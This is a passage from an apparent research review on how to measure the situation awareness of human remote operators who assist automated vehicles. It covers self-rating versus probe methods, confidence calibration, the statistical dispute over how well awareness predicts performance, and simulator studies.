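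Endsley's more basic objection is that pilots cannot rate what they do not know about. A pilot may feel fully aware while an unnoticed enemy aircraft is close behind. Likewise, an operator who never noticed the oncoming queue has no reason to give a low rating.

People also use scales differently. Some avoid the extremes, while others give nearly every item a six. Operators who suspect they could lose their jobs over low ratings have a reason to give high ones. It is therefore safer to compare an operator's ratings with their own earlier ones than with a colleague's, and to keep ratings out of decisions about individual staff. A company with control rooms in several countries should check that translated items mean the same thing to operators in each country.

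None of the fourteen reviews of SA measurement discussed earlier reported any evidence on the reliability of SART, the most popular self-rating tool. Reliability affects how large a change in score must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose an operator's total varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between equally difficult scenes. A difference of up to 11 points between two single ratings could then easily be due to chance. If 20 ratings are averaged before a change of display and another 20 after it, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, provided the errors are independent. Collecting that many is realistic because the questionnaire is quick to complete. But repetition does not remove a steady bias, such as a tendency to rate any new display highly.

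A company can estimate this variation by having operators rate several comparable recordings on different days. Until then, low ratings are probably more useful than small changes in the average. An operator who reports having understood little usually has a reason, so the recording of that request is a good one to review first. A high rating doesn't justify skipping a review, because the operator may have missed something important.

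## Why self-ratings and probe scores disagree

An operator can rate their awareness of the roadworks highly without knowing which traffic the worker was about to release. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, covers studies from several fields that compared self-ratings with scores from SAGAT probes, which halt the task, or SPAM probes, which do not. According to Moens and colleagues, some of these studies found moderate correlations between SART self-ratings and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation.

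Other questionnaires did little better. Results for CARS and MARS, the two military scales, were inconsistent. LETSSA, the scale for work in which little happens, correlated positively with SAGAT in a train simulator, but only one study tested this.

Endsley concluded that self-ratings and probes measure different things. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, she thinks researchers should use self-ratings only to measure people's confidence in their own SA. Endsley invented SAGAT, a probe method, and her meta-analysis supplied all the evidence on the validity of self-ratings in the fourteen reviews that Moens and colleagues covered. A low correlation between self-ratings and probe scores cannot show which measure is at fault. It counts against self-ratings only because there is separate evidence for probes, such as SAGAT's sensitivity to differences that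 theory predicts.

### Confidence and workload

Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload rather than their SA. If so, ratings should track confidence more closely than accuracy. One study that Moens and colleagues describe used Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), which measures the two separately. People who gave themselves higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate. This is only one study, however, and in another, QUASA scores correlated positively with both SAGAT and CARS.

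The separate parts of SART show the link to workload most clearly. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, an experiment with inexperienced pilots in a flight simulator, the average SART total fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when the pilots had to do a second task while flying. Their ratings of demand, which lower the total, rose by 4.4 points, and their ratings of supply, which raise it, rose by 1.6, for a net drop of 2.8. Lower ratings of understanding accounted for the remaining 0.7 points, a change that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). About four-fifths of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from the pilots reporting that they were busier.

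Moens and colleagues report that some studies instead found a positive correlation between SART and workload. Both results are possible because a harder task can also make people more alert and concentrated, which raises the supply part of the score. Workload can therefore raise or lower a SART total, so researchers cannot remove its influence with a simple correction.

Workload also affects SA. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. SA fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. A questionnaire that measured only workload could therefore appear to measure SA, because its scores and SA would both change when the task became harder. This may help explain why studies disagree. In a study that mixes easy and hard scenes, self-ratings and probe scores may both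 fall in the hard ones, but this shared influence disappears if all the scenes are equally hard.

Individual participants also differed widely from the average. Endsley and colleagues measured workload with participants' own ratings and a secondary task. For half the participants, SA correlated with only one of these measures, and for another 30 per cent it correlated with neither. A company could not safely infer an individual operator's awareness from how busy they felt.

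A gap between confidence and accuracy can look larger than it is. In *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, half of 40 nurses said they were very or extremely confident, but only 10 per cent achieved a "good" SAGAT score, which required full marks on all four parts of the test. The nurses averaged 2.3 out of 4, or 58 per cent. It is unclear whether "very confident" was too high a rating for someone who scored three out of four. To judge overconfidence, researchers need to measure confidence and accuracy on the same scale.

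### Noisy scores and different time spans

Self-ratings and probe scores could also disagree for less interesting reasons. If both contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the things they measure. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between self-ratings and probe scores is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35. With 30 participants, a correlation of that size would be significant only about half the time. A study would need about 60 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Counting the studies without a significant result may therefore overstate the disagreement. Pooling the correlations and correcting them for unreliability would be more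 informative.

Reliabilities this low are plausible. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, gave 35 firefighters 42 true-or-false statements about a simulated factory fire. The consistency between the statements was −0.01 out of a maximum of 1, so a firefighter who got one statement right was no more likely to get the others right. As with SAGAT, this does not necessarily mean that the same people would score differently on an equivalent test. But if the differences between the firefighters' totals were mostly due to chance, no other measure could correlate strongly with them.

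Random error weakens correlations but does not tend to reverse them, so it is a poor explanation for a study in which SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. Chance could still have produced that pattern in a single study, so the study is worth repeating.

The measures also cover different periods, because SART sums up a whole run while SAGAT samples a few moments of it. If the simulation stopped during a 30-second period when an operator had lost track of the traffic, the probe score would be low but the rating might be high, and both could be accurate. Researchers can check this explanation by asking for a rating at the same stop as the probes. They can also ask operators how confident they are in each answer, so that the rating and the score concern the same fact at the same moment.

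McGuinness, whose QUASA method asks people to rate their confidence in each probe answer, describes a 1997 study by Lee and colleagues that did the same with drivers. The drivers chose between two answers to questions such as how fast they were going, then rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 per cent. Older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones and clearly overconfident, while the younger drivers judged their accuracy better. Because each rating applied to a single answer, a difference in the time spans covered by ratings and probes cannot explain the older drivers' overconfidence.

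Most comparisons correlate self-ratings with probe scores across people, but people use rating scales differently. A more useful test is whether the same operator gives higher ratings in scenes where they answer more questions correctly. This requires several scenes per person, with enough questions in each to produce a reliable probe score.

### Studies that favour SART

Probes may also miss knowledge that operators use but cannot put into words, and a few studies have found that SART predicts performance better than probes do.

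In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, *Retrieving vehicle control after automation*, Hueting (2013) used both SAGAT and SART in a driving simulator. Participants who had not been following the traffic suddenly had to respond to a critical situation, and they had fewer accidents when they had more time. Only SART scores correlated with how critical the situation was and with the number of successful take-overs.

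SART may have measured a kind of awareness that Hueting's SAGAT questions missed, but both correlations could also have arisen without SART measuring awareness. A situation that leaves less time is more demanding, and higher demand by itself lowers the SART total. If the drivers filled in SART after the take-over, as is usual, they also knew whether they had crashed, which could have influenced their ratings.

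Two 2012 papers on human-robot teams reported similar results for SART. In *Individual Differences in SA Measurement and Performance* (2012), only SART explained differences in performance that the other SA measures did not. SPAM scores were instead related to individual differences between participants. Schuster, Keebler and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison Of Sa Measurement Techniques In A Human-Robot Team Task*, also found SART the best measure of the elements of SA useful for the mission, but advised against disregarding the other measures. The papers are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

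SART also compares well with probes in eye-tracking research. Moens and colleagues report that SART correlated significantly with at least one eye measure in three of five studies, compared with four of ten for SAGAT. However, workload affects both SART scores and eye movements, so it could explain these correlations.

Edgar and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with Endsley's by distinguishing actual SA, what people know about a situation, from perceived SA, how good they believe that knowledge to be. Perceived SA can affect decisions even when it is wrong. An operator at the roadworks who feels unsure may look at another camera before replying, while one who feels sure may send the car forward at once. A self-rating could therefore help predict what operators do without measuring what they know, so researchers who want to understand a decision need to measure both actual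 and perceived SA.

### A rear view that lowered the scores

Mutzenich's factor analysis used answers from an experiment that collected both self-ratings and probe scores. The experiment tested whether rear-view video and sound help people understand a driving scene shown on a screen. The 94 participants had held a UK driving licence for at least three years and took part online at home.

Mutzenich made four versions of each of the 16 driving videos: with the rear view, with sound, with both and with neither. Each participant watched four videos in each condition. After each video, they answered three questions about it and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 ("not at all confident or guessing") to 4 ("completely confident"), which gave 12 answers per person in each condition. After each block of four videos, participants also rated their mental workload and how immersed they felt.

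Participants answered only about half the questions correctly. Mutzenich had expected scores to be highest when participants had both the rear view and sound, but scores were significantly lower with the rear view. The effect was small, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation, and sound made no significant difference.

Participants' reports did not match this result. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. They felt most immersed with the rear view and no sound, although the average rating was only 21.5 out of 100, compared with 18.3 for sound and no rear view. Those who commented on the rear view said it had helped in busy moments, such as approaching a roundabout. A company that relied on comments like these would probably have kept the rear view without noticing any drawback.

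In the experiment, participants with a rear view were less aware of what was ahead, but this does not show that remote operators are better off without a rear camera. Mutzenich had to use the same questions in every condition, so none were about anything visible only behind the car. Looking at the rear view could not help participants answer and may have lost them time. The rear view also covered a corner of the front view, although Mutzenich checked that nothing needed for the answers was hidden there. In the roadworks test, a rear view could help participants answer the question about what was directly behind the car.

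Mutzenich then rescored the answers, counting only correct answers for which the participant had rated their confidence at 3 or 4. Scores fell by more than 25 per cent, which suggests that many correct answers had been guesses or at least uncertain. The rear view still lowered scores, and sound still made no significant difference.

This score limits the credit for lucky guesses, but it does not show how many mistakes were made with confidence. Two operators who each give 60 correct, confident answers out of 100 both score 60, even if one also gives 5 confident wrong answers and the other gives 35. The second operator is much more likely to act on a mistake. The score also treats a correct but uncertain answer the same as a confident mistake, even though uncertainty might prompt an operator to check. Reporting correct and incorrect answers separately at each level of confidence is therefore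 better.

### Asking for confidence after each question

*Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a method for doing this, developed for military exercises. People mark a statement about the situation true or false, then rate their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale from very low to very high. At the roadworks, the statement might be "The worker will release the oncoming traffic next."

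Researchers can use the method to assess calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches the correctness of their answers. A simple measure is the bias score, the average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A positive score indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

False statements have to be believable. McGuinness's team tested each statement on people who knew nothing about the exercise, and an intelligence specialist checked that it mattered to the task. Edgar and colleagues suggest basing the size of the error in a false statement on the precision the job requires. If an operator needs to know the gap beside the cones to within 20 centimetres, the statement should be wrong by slightly more than that.

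In February 2003, McGuinness's team used QUASA in a two-week exercise with teams from five countries. Participants judged five statements true or false every two hours, and 45 of them completed at least 100. All five teams were right about 71 per cent of the time. Team A accepted 81 per cent of the true statements, compared with an average of 68 per cent for the other teams. It also accepted 45 per cent of the false ones, more than any other team, because it was more inclined to answer "true". Researchers who use true-or-false questions should report the results for true and false statements separately.

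Team A also had the lowest confidence, with a bias score of −0.26. The two best-calibrated teams scored −0.07 and −0.08, and all five teams scored as underconfident. The confidence scale may have exaggerated the underconfidence. Participants were told to guess when they did not know the answer and to mark their confidence as "very low". But guesses on true-or-false statements are right half the time, so if "very low" converts to a figure below 50 per cent, people who report that they are guessing look underconfident. The scale that Lee and colleagues used, from 50 to 100 per cent, avoids this problem for questions with two possible answers.

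Asking operators to rate their confidence as either "sure" or "unsure" may be enough. McGuinness cites a study in which a two-point scale gave more sensitive results than a continuous one. Edgar and colleagues use four points, from "guess" to "certain", which researchers can later group into two. For remote assistance, the instructions could define "sure" as "sure enough to act on this without checking again". Operators would then be more likely to mean the same thing by "sure", and the rating would relate directly to the decision they have to make.

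Edgar and colleagues recommend at least 20 statements per scenario, because with fewer, a handful of answers can change the result too much. A single request for assistance cannot fit that many, so a company would have to combine answers from several scenes.

### A hundred answers

Suppose an operator answers 100 questions over many scenes and marks each answer as sure or unsure.

| | Sure | Unsure | Total |
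|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The operator gets 75 of 100 answers right and is sure of 75. If "sure" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0, the bias score is zero, which suggests perfect calibration even though 15 of the 75 confident answers (one in five) are wrong.

The bias score misses this because it compares only the totals. If the operator's confidence had nothing to do with whether they were right, a quarter of the confident answers would be wrong, the same share as among all answers. The actual share is a fifth, which is only slightly better, so this operator is poor at telling which answers to trust. Another operator with the same totals could be sure of all 75 right answers and unsure of all 25 wrong ones, and would therefore know exactly when to check.

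Suppose each operator checks every answer they are unsure of and corrects any mistakes they find. The operator in the table would correct 10 of the 25 errors and act on the other 15, while the second operator would correct all 25. Neither an accuracy score nor an average confidence rating would distinguish between them.

This difference matters most when an operator can authorise a vehicle to move. An operator who is unsure whether the worker is waving on this car or the van beside it can leave the car where it is, switch cameras or replay the last few seconds. The delay holds up traffic but usually leaves time to correct the mistake. An operator who is wrongly sure has no reason to do any of this, and the car may enter the open lane as the oncoming traffic sets off. Mutzenich cites a simulator study of fighter pilots in which overconfidence in SA predicted worse performance and fewer pilots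 surviving their missions.

An operator who is wrongly sure that the lane is clear could cause a crash, while the opposite error causes a delay. The company should therefore report confident errors separately for the questions that determine whether the car may move, and state how many of those errors would have led the operator to send the car forward.

Estimating an operator's rate of confident error also requires enough answers. If the 75 confident answers in the table were independent, the operator's true rate could plausibly be between about 12 and 30 per cent. That range is too wide to rank individual operators, but a company could combine answers from many operators to compare two displays.

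Operators who expect punishment for confident errors may start marking every answer "unsure". Confident errors would then become less common without any improvement in awareness. To detect this, the company should also track the share of correct answers that operators were sure of. In the table, that is 60 out of 75, or 80 per cent.

Confidence ratings can also help explain why an operator made a mistake. The operator in Austin who answered "No" to the question about the school bus may have been certain or may have had doubts. A "not sure" button that kept the car stationary might have helped an operator with doubts, but it would not have helped one who was certain, who might have needed a clearer image or a second person to check the answer.

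When many operators make the same confident error, the question may be flawed. Edgar and colleagues removed a statement about the factory fire, "There was only a small amount of storage", because only about 10 per cent of the firefighters judged it correctly, far fewer than if they had guessed. They suspected that people disagreed about what counted as a small amount. In a remote driving test, a similar result could also mean that a wide-angle camera makes every gap look wider than it is, leading the operators to make the same dangerous mistake. The researcher should therefore check the answer against the measured gap before deleting the question.

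## Whether a higher score means better operation

If a company tells a regulator that a new display has raised its operators' scores on probe questions from 70 to 80 per cent, the regulator will want to know whether the operators now make better decisions. That depends on how closely SA scores are related to performance. Researchers usually express this relationship as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, but they disagree about how strong it is.

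### From 0.46 to 0.29

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) concluded that SAGAT and SPAM both predict performance, with mean correlations of 0.46 and 0.41 respectively. A correlation of 0.46 would mean that SA scores account for about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² = 0.21).

*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) objects to how Endsley chose which correlations to include. Most papers report several correlations because they compare more than one SA score with more than one performance measure. Endsley gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant, and half marks if the best was marginally significant. She averaged the significant and marginally significant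 correlations and left out the rest. Her reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures".

It is reasonable to expect situation awareness (SA) to predict performance only when it concerns information relevant to the task. Knowing what is behind a car, for example, should not help an operator judge the gap beside traffic cones. But Endsley used the results to decide which correlations were relevant, so a missing correlation between SA and performance could never count against the claim that SA predicts performance.

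Bakdash and colleagues went back to the 46 papers that Endsley had used for this question and found usable figures in 38 of them. These papers reported 241 correlations between situation awareness and performance, of which only 117 were significant. The average of all 241 was 0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance, and 92 per cent of the correlations were below 0.46.

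The lower figure, 0.29, may still be too high. Fourteen of the papers tested 139 further links without giving the numbers, typically because the results were not significant. Ten papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of these had ten participants but reported a correlation as though there were 54. On the other hand, the 241 correlations probably include some between kinds of knowledge and kinds of performance that nobody would expect to be related, and these pull the average down.

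### What a study of 24 people can find

The median sample in these papers was 24 people. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, even in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a positive link. If the true correlation is 0.29, every significant result from samples this size overestimates it, and so does the average of those results.

A single test on 24 people would detect a true correlation of 0.29 only 41 per cent of the time. But the papers typically reported three correlations for each SA measure. If the three tests were independent, the chance that at least one would detect a true correlation of that size is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent. The table extends this calculation and compares it with the case where SA and performance are unrelated.

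| Correlations tested | Chance of at least one significant result if the true correlation is 0.29 | Chance if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 14% |
| 4 | 88% | 19% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |

When a study runs several tests on data from the same people, the tests are not independent, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually somewhat lower than it would be if they were. A study that tries enough combinations of measures will still usually find a significant result by chance.

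A study needs about 72 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29 with a single one-tailed test, or about 91 with a two-tailed test. That is at least as many operators as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026. A company with fewer operators can still get useful results by testing each of them on many scenes and naming in advance the one or two correlations it expects to find.

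According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley also used the "at least one" rule to calculate the sensitivity of each measure. SAGAT's 94 per cent may therefore partly result from how many comparisons each study made. Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### The dispute since 2020

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues followed their critique with a systematic review, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022). It collected 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA, and found a mean correlation of 0.26.

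For anyone planning a test, the range of correlations matters more than the mean. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.60, SA would account for more than a third of the variation in performance, while at −0.15, people with better SA would perform slightly worse. Much of this spread reflects real differences rather than chance, and the researchers could not explain it. A company therefore cannot assume that 0.26, or any other average, applies to its own operators, and has to measure the link between SA and performance in the job they do.

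De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cited the work of Bakdash's group as evidence that the field relies on weak concepts. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied briefly in *Human factors and ergonomics* that the group had ignored how particular aspects of SA logically relate to particular aspects of performance. They also repeated that 89 per cent of studies with objective measures had found SA predictive, with a mean correlation of 0.46.

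The reply does not address the main criticism, that Endsley used statistical significance to decide what was relevant. The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence, because even if the true correlation were only 0.29, a study of 24 people that ran four independent tests would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Endsley and Sasangohar do have a point about relevance, though, because an average over every reported pair can understate how well the right questions predict the right outcome. Researchers could settle this by stating before a study which questions should predict which decisions, and then reporting all of those results. Until enough studies do so, 0.26 to 0.29 is the better estimate for a typical pair of measures, and the figure for well-chosen pairs is probably higher by an unknown amount.

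In a rejoinder in *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) accept that SA measures predict performance and suggest that the correlation might approach 0.50 in ideal conditions, such as when each person completes many trials. This is plausible, because repetition reduces random error in the scores. They add that the method hardly seems to matter, since a single self-rating predicts performance about as well as SAGAT does. Self-reports of almost any kind, including confidence and workload, correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5, so a correlation in that range does not prove that a questionnaire or test measures SA.

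The newest synthesis does not change the earlier conclusions much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Many of the 265 effect sizes concern seven factors that may influence SA, rather than its link to performance. Of these factors, task type had the strongest association with SA, which is another reason not to apply results from pilots or nurses to remote operators.

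None of these correlations shows that raising SA improves performance. Experienced operators may score higher on the questions and also make better decisions because they have practised both. If so, a display that raised new operators' scores might leave their decisions unchanged. A designer who wants to claim that a display improves operation should measure decisions in the same trial.

### Why awareness and results can come apart

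SA can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with performance, because performance also depends on many other things, including luck. An operator who never looks at the oncoming queue may send the car into the open lane and avoid a collision because the first driver in the queue has stopped to check a phone. Another operator may read the scene perfectly and still have the car hit by a driver who ignores the worker. Over thousands of requests, the operator who looks should do better, but a trial with a few dozen scenes and hardly any collisions may not show it. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, a guide for people who test military systems, therefore warn against inferring good SA from good performance.

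Automation can also hide an operator's mistakes. If the operator wrongly tells the car to go and its collision avoidance stops it at the cones, the log records a safe outcome. The better the automation is at catching errors, the weaker the link between the operator's SA and what happens on the road. The link is stronger when the automation relies on the operator's answer, as it did in Austin when the car drove past the school bus. Researchers should therefore score the operator's decision separately from the outcome to find out how much awareness matters.

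Most decisions also depend on only part of the knowledge a test covers. Suppose a test has nine equally difficult, unrelated questions, and the decision to go depends on knowing only one of the answers. If that answer correlates at 0.6 with making the right decision, the total score will correlate at only 0.2, because the other eight questions add variation unrelated to the decision (0.6 ÷ √9 = 0.2). A researcher would find a weak link between "SA" and performance even though one piece of knowledge mattered a great deal.

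In a study of fighter pilots, the link between awareness and performance depended on which outcome was measured. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports on 39 pilots who flew simulated missions in 15 teams of four. Afterwards, an interviewer compared what each team had known at critical moments with a reconstruction of the mission. Teams with more accurate awareness lost fewer aircraft at all three levels of difficulty. But in the two harder conditions, awareness had no significant link with how many enemy aircraft they shot down. The teams had fired many of their missiles early, when even those with little shared data had time to find their targets. Awareness mattered more later, after they had turned away to escape enemy missiles and had to find the enemy again.

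The benefit also shrank as awareness improved. On the fitted curve for the medium condition, predicted losses fall from about 1.6 aircraft at an awareness index of 2.0 to 0.7 at 2.5 and 0.2 at 3.0. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak links because they looked for a straight-line relationship. Some of the flattening was inevitable because a team cannot lose fewer than zero aircraft. Fifteen teams are also too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the interviews took place when everyone could know who had been shot down, which may have influenced the scores. Still, a similar pattern is likely in remote assistance, where seeing the oncoming queue could prevent a crash but also knowing the make of each car in it would not help.

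Gaining awareness also takes time. Mansikka and colleagues cite earlier research on a command and control task in which the effort of building high SA could do more harm than good, because people neglected other necessary tasks. An operator who checks every camera before answering would score well on the nine roadworks questions but might hold up traffic longer than necessary.

### What a pass mark would have to rest on

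A correlation shows that higher SA scores tend to go with better performance, but not what score is needed for acceptable performance. Green and colleagues report that military operational testing has no single standard method or metric for SA, so even there a threshold from one test would not apply to another. For systems designed to improve SA, they recommend comparing operators' scores with the new system and the old one. The scope statement of the BSI guide to remote operation does not give a target score.

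Percentages also depend on how the researcher built the test. Dropping the easiest questions, as Mutzenich did, lowers scores without making anyone less aware. In the roadworks scene that Schwindt and colleagues tested, drivers averaged 46 per cent on the unweighted score and 56 per cent on the weighted one, so whether the average driver reached a pass mark of 50 per cent would depend on the weighting.

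Even a well-built test would sort individual operators poorly if its total score had only a typical correlation with performance. Suppose a company tests 100 operators and fails the 20 with the lowest SA scores. If SA and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.29, those 20 will include only six or seven of the 20 worst performers, compared with about four if the company picked 20 people at random. The other 13 or so worst performers would pass, and about as many people who were not among the worst would fail. With Endsley's figure of 0.46, the 20 who failed would include about eight of the worst performers. Neither correlation would justify deciding on someone's job from a total score alone.

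A pass mark is easier to justify for a few critical facts than for a total score. An operator who does not know whether oncoming traffic is about to move should not send the car into the open lane, even if they answer the other eight questions correctly. The company can base this requirement on the task analysis and on evidence that operators who get the fact wrong make dangerous decisions. It should collect that evidence from different operators than those it used to choose the threshold, because a threshold usually seems to work better for the group it was fitted to than for others.

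The company would also need to test each operator on many scenes. An operator who answers a critical question correctly 20 times out of 20 could still have a true error rate of up to 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the operator would need 59 correct answers in a row, all from different scenes. A regulator offered a pass mark should ask how many scenes each operator faced, which mistakes the test treats as critical, and how often people who passed later made those mistakes.

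## Testing in a simulator

An operator who has to answer 59 critical questions about 59 different scenes might wait months for enough suitable requests from real vehicles. In a simulator, a researcher can present the scenes in a few days. This is one reason researchers have used more SA tools in simulations than in real work (84 per cent of tools against 48 per cent, where the setting was reported).

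A simulator also provides a complete ground truth, because its log contains the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, including those the operator could not see. Every operator can meet the same roadworks, with the worker turning round at the same second, so differences in scores do not come from differences in traffic. The researcher can blank the screens without leaving a real car unattended, and nobody is hurt if the operator gives a wrong answer.

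### Video, desktop simulation and full workstations

Recorded video is the cheapest form of simulation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used an online survey with three SAGAT questions about each driving scenario, one for each level of SA. The study concerned people inside automated cars, but the format would also suit remote assistance. Video of a real street also shows real people. An animated worker's wave may be much clearer or much stranger than a real one, so video may be better for questions about gestures.

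The main weakness of video is that participants cannot change the scene. If an operator decides that the car should wait and the car in the video then drives off, the researcher cannot see what the operator would have done next. A desktop simulation responds to the operator's input, and a full workstation adds the screens, alarms and controls of the real job.

| | What the operator can do | What the researcher can ask or record |
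|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Watch, answer questions and choose an action | Anything visible in the video, and what happened next in the recording |
| Desktop simulation | Switch cameras, send instructions and see the vehicle respond | Also anything hidden from view, and what follows from a wrong decision |
| Full workstation | Use the real layout, deal with alarms and look after several vehicles | Also which screen the operator used, which alarms they missed and how they handled two requests at once |

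A study with a narrow question does not need a full workstation. Video is enough to test whether people can read a worker's signal through a compressed image, but not whether they would notice the request while dealing with another car.

### Studies of remote operation

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a seven-screen prototype for assisting automated shuttle buses in Germany. Their 34 participants were aged 23 to 31 and had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires of a technical supervisor.

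Each participant handled three requests. In the first, the vehicle had stopped at a puddle that reflected nearby buildings, and the participant had to clear the vehicle to continue. In the second, they had to set a path around a parked vehicle. In the third, they had to choose a new route because a road was closed. They handled each request once on its own and twice while doing an extra task. In this task, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit (1-back) or the one before that (2-back). The extra task stood in for other duties, such as a request from a second vehicle. The table gives averages over the three requests.

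| Extra task | SART score (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) | Time to resolve the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.5 | 43 seconds |
| 1-back | 7.1 | 8.7 | 41 seconds |
| 2-back | 6.0 | 10.3 | 47 seconds |

SART was the study's only measure of SA. Scores were significantly lower with the 2-back task than in the other two conditions. But the extra task could have lowered the total simply by using up spare attention.

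Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants obtained sufficient situation awareness, and note that the scores were above 4, the middle of the scale. But a score above 4 does not show that someone understood the situation adequately. Someone who rates demand 1, the lowest rating, and supply and understanding a middling 4 each scores 4 − (1 − 4) = 7, which is close to the averages in the table.

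The participants' actions don't show what they understood either. The screen suggested actions such as "Give Clearance", and the experimenter had already guided everyone through all three requests. By the last run, participants were dealing with the same request for the fourth time. They could have cleared the vehicle to drive through the puddle without looking at it. A freeze probe asking whether anyone was standing nearby would have helped show whether they had looked.

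A Swedish study used a looser design to explore what operators of automated trucks would need. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) recruited 15 employees of the truck maker Scania, eight of whom developed automated vehicle functions. Each participant looked after ten simulated trucks driving between two freight hubs. One desk had screens for monitoring and assistance, and another had a steering wheel and pedals. A test leader sitting behind the participant introduced five kinds of event. When a bathtub blocked part of the road, for example, the participant had to let the truck cross the side line. Roadworks only delayed the trucks and required no action.

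Participants thought aloud and gave interviews afterwards, but the researchers did not score their situation awareness. Several participants missed alarms. At the driving desk, they made little use of the truck's other camera views, which were on the monitoring desk. These observations suggest good probe questions, such as which truck raised the latest alarm or what was beside the truck, but they do not show how often operators would answer incorrectly.

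Recent British work has concentrated on monitoring. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people watched 3, 5, 7 and 9 automated vehicles on one large screen, for 15 minutes each. Each vehicle appeared as a video playback. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, a text message explained why, and a coloured border indicated the risk that it was stuck. Participants had to pick out the vehicles that needed help and assign them to another operator. About every ten minutes, each vehicle made a stop designed to tempt participants to intervene.

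The main paper on this experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), reports that SA was highest with five vehicles, and that people watching only three tended to intervene unnecessarily. Coventry University has presented five vehicles as enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator, but the best number probably depends on how often the vehicles stop. In 15 minutes, participants would have met four or five of the tempting stops with three vehicles, and 13 or 14 with nine. If a service's vehicles rarely stopped, someone watching five might have as little to do as the participants who watched three. Anyone using the figure would also need to check which SA measure it rests on, since participants could rate their own SA highest with five vehicles simply because that workload feels comfortable.

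The 2026 paper shows that a correct decision can reveal little about SA. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle's message requested help, and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. They could have done this by reading the messages without watching the video. Stop length was another clue, as participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (r = 0.83). The tempting stops lasted 51 seconds on average, compared with about 20 seconds for stops in general.

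Normally, the border turned amber once a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. When the researchers removed this alert from some stops, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people that the system had registered the stop. But without the alert, the border presumably stayed green, and participants had learned that green meant the vehicle was moving. Intervening is sensible when the display shows a stationary vehicle as moving, so some of the "unnecessary" interventions may have come from people who understood the display well. A probe about the vehicle's displayed state could have tested this.

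### How a simulator can mislead

People who take part in an experiment expect something to happen. In every trial of the vest experiment by Wang and colleagues, other vehicles closed in about ten seconds after the start, and a sound announced them. Schrank and colleagues presented the request 25 seconds into every run that had an extra task. Neither study tested whether participants would notice something unusual after an uneventful hour.

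Participants who anticipate requests may react faster from run to run, or glance at the request panel just before a request is due. In the German study, participants took about 7 seconds to accept a request without the extra task and about 6 seconds with it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and practice or anticipation could explain its direction, because the runs without the extra task always came first. Random waits and runs without a request make requests harder to anticipate. Chen, Korver and Phillips (2025), in *NAVI*, a research poster on assisting robotaxis, treat the length and variability of the wait as a factor to study in its own right, because it may affect both SA and workload.

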